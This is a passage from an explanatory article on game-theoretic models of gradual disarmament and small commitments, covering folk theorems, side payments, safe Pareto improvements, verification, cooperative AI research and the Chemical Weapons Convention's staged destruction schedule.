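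The theorem guarantees payoffs but not particular actions, as another of Deng and Conitzer's examples shows. In it, a lone defector gets 12 instead of 4, so Row's payoff is 3 + 9p − 3q − 8pq. If the players aim for mutual cooperation, their caps get stuck above 3/4. Below that level a player could get more than 3 by stopping, and no single permitted cut is large enough to skip that range.

But the players can do better than mutual cooperation. If both cap the probability of Defect at 1/2, all four outcomes are equally likely, and each player expects (3 + 0 + 12 + 1)/4 = 4. They can reach this point by taking turns lowering their caps. Row goes to 8/11 (about 0.73), then Column to 0.63, then Row to 0.58, and the caps converge to 1/2. Mutual cooperation was out of reach only because both players gain more from partial disarmament.

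An infinite path would be of little practical use, so Deng and Conitzer also work out how quickly the players can get close to their target security levels. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and n strategies per player, a path of O(1/ε) steps, or at most a fixed multiple of 1/ε, can bring both security levels within nε of their targets. The path is an nε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than nε by deviating. No coin is needed, because the players stop after a set number of steps and the gain from skipping the last one is tiny. Halving the remaining error takes about twice as many steps. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players get close much faster than this bound. After ten halvings each, the last player to move would gain less than 0.001 by skipping its final cut.

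### Fractions of weapons

In Deng and Conitzer's second paper, fractional disarmament lets players give up part of a resource. Suppose the two players in the earlier example have only the weapon x, which gives its user 1 and the opponent −2. Neither would scrap all of it at once, because the other would then keep its own. If they can take turns halving their stocks, player 0's k-th cut gives it a payoff of −3/2ᵏ and player 1 a payoff of 0 if play stops there. Player 1's k-th cut then brings both payoffs to −1/2ᵏ. The payoff from continuing approaches 0 for both players, and neither can get more than 0 by stopping on its own turn.

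Halving is the fastest safe pace in this example. If player 0 began by cutting its stock to 40%, player 1 could stop and get 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. The weapon itself is the only deterrent the path needs, and its owner gains by using it. The path therefore works even where using a separate deterrent, like the earlier y, would hurt its owner too much.

The folk theorem for resources holds for any number of players. Players can approach any set of payoffs strictly above their security levels along an equilibrium path, as long as some combination of resource use produces those payoffs without anyone using a resource that harms its owner. This last condition is needed because players can always use nothing. The theorem also holds under subgame perfection if the SLAP, the security level against an opponent who will not harm itself, replaces the ordinary security level.

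With three or more players, the rules need another move, Pass. Two players may have to take turns disarming while a third waits, and without Pass the third would have to give something up or end the disarmament stage. The stage also ends if all the players pass in a row.

More players also make it riskier for each to disarm as fast as possible, because they could reach a point where nobody can safely take another step. Deng and Conitzer therefore use a more cautious method. It calculates how far each player could safely go alone, then has each player in turn go one nth of the shortest of these distances, where n is now the number of players. In the example with weapon x, each player could safely halve its stock. The method has both go halfway to that point, so each keeps three-quarters of its stock in the first round.

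Despite this caution, the players get close to their target within O(n² log 1/ε) steps. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% only doubles this bound, whereas it multiplies the 2017 bound for mixed strategies by 100. A player can gain at most Vε by deviating, where V is the sum of the sizes of all the resources' effects on the players.

Under Nash equilibrium, finding the shortest path is easy for two players. On its first turn, each player gives up the resources that benefit both sides, since these deter nobody. It then gives up the weapons that benefit it and harm the opponent, starting with those that bring it the most gain per unit of harm. Until its last turn, it keeps the resources that bring it no benefit, since these can serve only as threats. On each turn, it gives up as much as the opponent's security level allows. With many players, finding the shortest path is NP-complete even if each player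 has only one resource. The players can still find a workable path quickly, but they may have no quick way to tell whether a shorter one exists.

### Small promises instead of small cuts

Small steps also help when players promise to pay one another instead of giving up options. In Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000), players make binding promises before a game, all at once and with no limit on the amounts. A promise can depend on what everyone does. Jackson and Wilkie show that such promises often fail to produce an efficient outcome, even though anyone who gains from another player's action could pay for it.

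In one of their examples, two people decide whether to contribute to a public good. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that person gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each promised the other 2 for contributing, it would be an equilibrium for both to contribute. But if Column makes this promise, Row does better by promising Column slightly more than 1 for every contribution that either of them makes. Column then contributes, Row doesn't, and Row gets almost 3 while Column gets almost nothing. The efficient promises are therefore not stable, because each player would rather use its promise to change the game in its own favour.

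*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) avoids this problem by limiting how much players can promise at once. In each round, every player may promise payments for each possible outcome, up to a small cap. A player can promise to give the money to other players or to burn it. Everyone sees the promises and votes on whether to hold another round. If anyone votes to stop, the players play the game with all the promises made so far.

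| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1: B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The only equilibrium is for both to play A, although both playing B would produce a total of 7. With unlimited promises, player 1 needs to pay only 1 to make (B, B) an equilibrium, which would leave player 2 with −2, worse off than with no promises. With a cap of 1 per round, the players can do better. Player 1 promises 1 more for (B, B) in each of six rounds, and both then play B, for payoffs of (4, 3). If player 1 stops after one promise, both players go back to A and get 0. The threat to return to A is credible because A is still the best reply to A, and no single promise of 1 can change that.

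The general theorem shows that, for a small enough cap, players can divide the highest possible total payoff in any way that leaves each of them strictly better off than in a given Nash equilibrium of the original game. They can reach each such division in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If players can only burn money, they can still reach any outcome that is strictly better for everyone than the original equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues compare their result to disarmament, where players also avoid exposing themselves too much at once. They give no practical formula for how small the cap must be, and the number of rounds grows as the cap shrinks.

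The theorem does not cover degenerate equilibria, including those that a tiny change in payoffs can destroy. Geffner and colleagues give an example.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 5, 0 | 9, 2 | 7, 1 |
| **Player 1: C** | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 6, 6 |

Both players would prefer (C, C) to the equilibrium (A, A), but at (A, A) each would do equally well by switching to B. No matter how small the cap is, player 1 can promise to burn a little money if both play A, and to pay player 2 a little if player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B. If player 1 then ends the promise-making, (B, B) is the only equilibrium left. Player 1 gets 9 and player 2 gets 2, less than the 5 player 2 would have had without any promises. If (A, A) were worth 5.5 to each player instead of 5, a cap below 0.25 would prevent this, and the players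 could reach (C, C).

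## Why does cooperative AI research cite the model, and how closely does it fit real arms reduction?

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposes research on how AI could help people and machines improve their joint welfare. It focuses on four abilities: understanding others, communicating, making commitments and creating institutions. The discussion of commitment cites Deng and Conitzer's 2017 paper in one sentence. After suggesting work on contract languages and on algorithms for choosing what to commit to, Dafoe and colleagues add that researchers could study particular domains "such as disarmament". The aim would be to find "favorable commitment perturbations to the game that increase welfare", or ways of binding the players that leave them better off. They do not discuss the model's results.

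Dafoe and colleagues treat commitment separately because understanding and communication cannot solve every problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players already know everything about the game, and each does better by defecting no matter what they say to each other. Dafoe and colleagues classify commitment devices by three distinctions, which apply to a disarmament move as follows.

| Distinction | What it means | A removal in a disarmament game |
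|---|---|---|
| Soft or hard | A soft device changes the reward for an action, for instance through a penalty. A hard device takes the action away. | Hard |
| Unilateral or multilateral | One player can make a unilateral commitment alone. A multilateral one needs the consent of others, as a contract does. | Unilateral |
| Unconditional or conditional | A conditional commitment depends on events or on what others do. | Unconditional |

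Dafoe and colleagues write that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma, but an unconditional one is not. If one player promises to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other must choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If a player simply gives up Defect, the other can exploit them by defecting.

This is right for a single commitment but not for a series of small ones. Players who take turns lowering their caps on Defect can approach full cooperation, although no cap depends on what the other player does. Instead, each player plans to make its next cut only if the other has made its previous one. Nothing binds the players to this plan, but they follow it because doing so is in their interest.

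Conditional commitments can work in one step, but they require more from the players. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* describes an extreme case, Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code. A program can therefore be written to cooperate only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. The players must be able to show each other how they will decide, and be unable to change it afterwards. Disarmament requires only that they can give something up in public, and Dafoe and colleagues suggest that unilateral, unconditional commitments may be the most accessible kind.

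The simpler device takes time and exposes the players to some risk. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player who halves its cap at the start loses 0.5 if the other player then stops. Cutting the cap by a tenth each time limits the risk to 0.1 per cut, but it then takes 44 cuts instead of 7 to bring the cap below 1%.

### Agreeing on an equilibrium

A disarmament path that benefits both players if both follow it does not help a player who expects the other to stop. In games with resources, the bad equilibrium in which nobody disarms can be as credible as the good one. Deng and Conitzer prove that every Nash equilibrium of the original resource game has a subgame-perfect counterpart in the disarmament game with the same payoffs. In this counterpart, every player chooses Play at every opportunity, then uses whatever remains of the resources it would have used in the original equilibrium.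 Since the others give up nothing in return, no player gains by disarming.

In the example with weapons x and y, the good and bad equilibria differ only in what player 1 expects after player 0 has scrapped x. Player 1 disarms if it expects player 0 to retaliate with y, but keeps its own x and gains 1 if it expects player 0 to leave y unused. Either expectation can be correct, because player 0 loses nothing by using y. Deng and Conitzer expect players to reach a better equilibrium, but this is therefore a guess about behaviour that their theorems cannot settle. The folk theorems make the guess harder to rely on, because they allow many outcomes, and players must agree on one of them, and on how fast to disarm, before they start.

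Some laboratory evidence suggests that small commitments help people agree. *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment* (Avoyan and Ramos, 2023) studied the minimum-effort game, in which each member of a group chooses a costly level of effort and everyone's reward depends on the lowest level chosen. Everyone does best if all work hard, but one cautious member can waste the others' effort, and groups often fail to coordinate. Avoyan and Ramos let players talk while gradually committing to what they said. In theory, this leaves the efficient outcome as the only equilibrium, much as in Dutta and Ishii's coordination games. In the experiment, players earned significantly more than before and came closer to the efficient outcome than with several kinds of non-binding talk.

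*One Step at a Time* reports a related experiment in which groups had to reach a threshold of contributions. Groups coordinated on a high threshold more successfully when it had risen gradually than when it started high or jumped from low to high.

Players in these experiments lacked confidence in one another, but they had no reason to cheat, because anyone who expected the rest of the group to work hard did best by working hard too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player who expects cooperation still gains by defecting. The experiments support the idea that people can reach a good equilibrium in small steps, but they are weak evidence about rivals who could exploit each other's concessions.

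When players' interests conflict, timing also affects which equilibrium they reach. Sugaya and co-authors analysed a preparation phase in which players can revise their planned actions at random moments before a deadline. If two players agree on the best outcome, it is the only equilibrium outcome. If the game has two equilibria and each player prefers a different one, the result depends on the payoffs and on how often each player gets a chance to revise.

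Turn order has a similar effect in a disarmament game. In the game of chicken, each player wants the other to yield, and both suffer if neither does. The first player to move can give up the option of yielding, and the other player's best response is then to yield. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some abilities that support cooperation are closely related to those that support coercion, and removing one's own options can serve either purpose.

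### Improvements that need no prediction

Sauerberg and Oesterheld try to do without a prediction about which equilibrium players will choose, a problem they call arguably unsolvable. They ask when giving up options is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes no player worse off, and can make some better off, however the original game would have gone. To compare the games before and after a removal, they make two assumptions:

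- Taking away a strictly dominated option does not change how people play.
- People play two games in the same way if the games have the same structure and no strictly dominated options. Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if relabelling the options and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other.

The first assumption is enough for the prisoner's dilemma. In the original game, both players would defect and receive payoffs of (1, 1). If both give up Defect, the only outcome left is (3, 3).

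The second assumption matters when nobody can predict how the original game would end. Suppose two countries in a dispute can each press their claim or yield. The table shows their payoffs first if both have a certain weapon, then if neither does.

| | Column yields | Column presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 3, 3 → 4, 4 | 1, 4 → 2, 5 |
| **Row presses** | 4, 1 → 5, 2 | 0, 0 → 1, 1 |

If only one country is armed, it gets 6 and the other gets −1, whatever they do about the claim. Both therefore stay armed, and any of the four armed outcomes might follow. If both give up the weapon, they face the same game with 1 added to every payoff. By the second assumption, they end up in the same cell as they would have with weapons, and each gains 1, even if that cell is the clash in which both press.

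The second assumption may not hold for people. A country that presses its claim when it has a powerful weapon might yield without one, even if the payoffs have the same structure.

Even if countries know that disarmament would be a safe improvement, they may not have a safe way to carry it out. In this example, if they remove whole options in turn, one country must give up its last armed option first. The other can then guarantee itself a payoff of 6, more than it could get in any unarmed outcome, so it stops disarming. The countries can therefore never reach the unarmed game in equilibrium. Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by also allowing multilateral disarmament, in which each player's promise takes effect only if the other makes the matching promise.

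Doing without a prediction also makes a proposal harder to check. A computer can quickly verify a disarmament path in Deng and Conitzer's model. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that checking whether a removal is a safe improvement is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. Researchers commonly believe this problem is harder than those in P but easier than the NP-complete ones. The result holds even when one of two players gives up a single option. Improvements that need only the first assumption, like the one in the prisoner's dilemma, are quick to check. Finding a safe removal remains NP-complete even if only one player may give anything up.

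### Can disarmament resolve every social dilemma?

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, by Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), claims that disarmament cannot resolve every social dilemma. This is true when players remove whole options at once, but when they remove options gradually, it depends on what counts as resolving a dilemma.

Willis and colleagues define a strict social dilemma as a game in which cooperation by any player always raises the group's total payoff, each player always gains individually by defecting, and everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When one of two players defects, that player gains while the total falls, so the other must lose. A defector therefore does worst when the other player defects too, and each player's security level is its payoff from mutual defection, which is lower than its payoff from mutual cooperation.

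Deng and Conitzer's folk theorem for caps therefore covers every strict dilemma with two players. It guarantees each player at least its payoff from mutual cooperation. No other outcome has as high a total payoff, so the players must end up cooperating. The threat that keeps players on the path is also credible, because the punishment is to defect, which the punisher would prefer anyway.

But Willis and colleagues count a dilemma as resolved only if an outcome with the highest total payoff is dominant, meaning that each player would choose its part in that outcome whatever the others did. A disarmament path does not meet this standard, because if Row expects Column to stop at the next turn, Row does better to stop first. Willis and colleagues' own method meets it. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, for example, cooperation becomes dominant if each player agrees to give the other slightly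 more than a quarter of its winnings. This requires a binding contract and a currency that both players value equally, and rival states may have neither.

Only the theorem for fractional disarmament applies to larger groups, so Deng and Conitzer's results do not settle dilemmas with many players and more complicated payoffs.

### Hidden stocks, rearmament and uncertain payoffs

The example in which two players take turns halving their stocks of weapon x shows how much disarmament depends on removals being visible and permanent. Using the weapon adds 1 to a player's own payoff and subtracts 2 from the opponent's. If both players disarm honestly, this leads to a payoff of 0 for each.

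Suppose player 0 announces its cuts but secretly keeps everything. After one round, player 1 has half its stock left, and player 0 would get 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 0 by stopping, no more than by being honest. After two rounds, player 1 has a quarter left, so player 0 can stop and get 1/2. Player 1 then gets 1/4 − 2 = −1.75, worse than the −1 it would have had without any disarmament.

Players on a disarmament path must be able to check each cut before they make the next one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld require less verification, because they consider promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do. Checking afterwards is enough if a court will punish cheats or their reputations will suffer, but it comes too late for a player who has already disarmed in response to a false report.

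Partial information may not help much. Deck and Nikiforakis (2011), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, found that almost all groups reached the best equilibrium when members could watch everyone's choices in real time. Groups whose members could see only their immediate neighbours in a circle did no better than groups with no monitoring. As in the other minimum-effort experiments, nobody had a reason to cheat, so rivals would probably need at least as much information.

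Rearmament creates a different problem. When both players in the example have a quarter of their stocks left, each gets 1/4 − 2 × 1/4 = −1/4. A player who could rebuild its full stock at a cost of c would get 1 − 2 × 1/4 − c = 1/2 − c, so rebuilding is worthwhile if c is below 3/4. As the stocks approach zero, this threshold rises to 1, the weapon's full value to its owner. If the other side can rebuild just as fast, the gain disappears, because both players end up at −1 minus the cost of rebuilding. Disarmament can therefore survive without permanent removals if c is high enough, or if the other side would notice in time to respond.

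*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the board game Diplomacy so that each player's yearly score is the number of supply centres they control minus the number of military units they keep. Time matters in this game because players who disband units to earn points can later rebuild them and seize undefended centres.

Mukobi and colleagues analyse a plan for a simplified board with at least six players. Everyone disbands in the winter of a chosen year, and if anyone breaks the agreement, the others join forces to take that player's centres. Everyone is better off the earlier they disband. The plan is an equilibrium for every choice of year except two years before the end of the game. At that point, a player who breaks the agreement has time to capture enough centres to profit, but the others do not have time to retaliate.

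Players who wait until the last winter to disband risk almost nothing, but they earn points only then. To disband earlier, they must coordinate to punish any player who rearms. In Deng and Conitzer's two-player model, by contrast, the injured player needs no allies, and the cheat can use only the options it has left. Mukobi and colleagues had language models play the full game. Most of the 2023 models they tested achieved high welfare by demilitarising together, but were easy to exploit.

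The model also requires each side to know how much the other values its own weapons and fears its rival's. Halving the stock of weapon x is safe only if the weapon's damage to the opponent is really at least 2. If the damage is 1.5, an opponent facing half a stock can keep its own and get 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so it stops disarming. A player who is unsure can take smaller steps. Cutting a quarter of the stock at a time is safe as long as the damage is at least 4/3, so a slower schedule can withstand some errors that would ruin a faster one.

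### A treaty schedule

Neither of Deng and Conitzer's papers analyses a treaty, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is a useful comparison because it required states to destroy their weapons in stages. States that joined at the start had to destroy at least 1% of their most dangerous category of chemical weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all within ten. International inspectors verify the destruction.

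Some of this resembles fractional disarmament. Each state gives up a share of its stock, the early steps are small, and other states can learn whether it has complied. But states work towards common deadlines instead of taking turns, and they do not have to wait for a rival to finish one stage before beginning the next.

The payoffs of weapon x give a rough test of the schedule. Suppose one state always completes a stage before its rival begins it. When the first state has cut to 80%, its rival still has 99% and would get 0.99 − 1.6 = −0.61 by stopping. At the next stage, the rival would get 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3. Both payoffs are below 0, so the rival continues. In the last stage, the first state goes from 55% to nothing, and its rival would do better by stopping, since it could keep its 55% and get 0.55. Under the model, this stage would have to be split into many smaller cuts, and even then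 the stocks would only approach zero.

A real treaty must have a last step, so something other than the remaining chemical weapons has to make that step safe. States that scrap their chemical weapons still have other arms, which can deter an attack as y did in Deng and Conitzer's two-weapon example. Governments may also care about their reputations, or see little military value in the weapons they are giving up. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, while the United States still had some of its own. If only the payoffs of weapon x had mattered, the United States would have kept its remaining weapons, but it finished destroying them in 2023.
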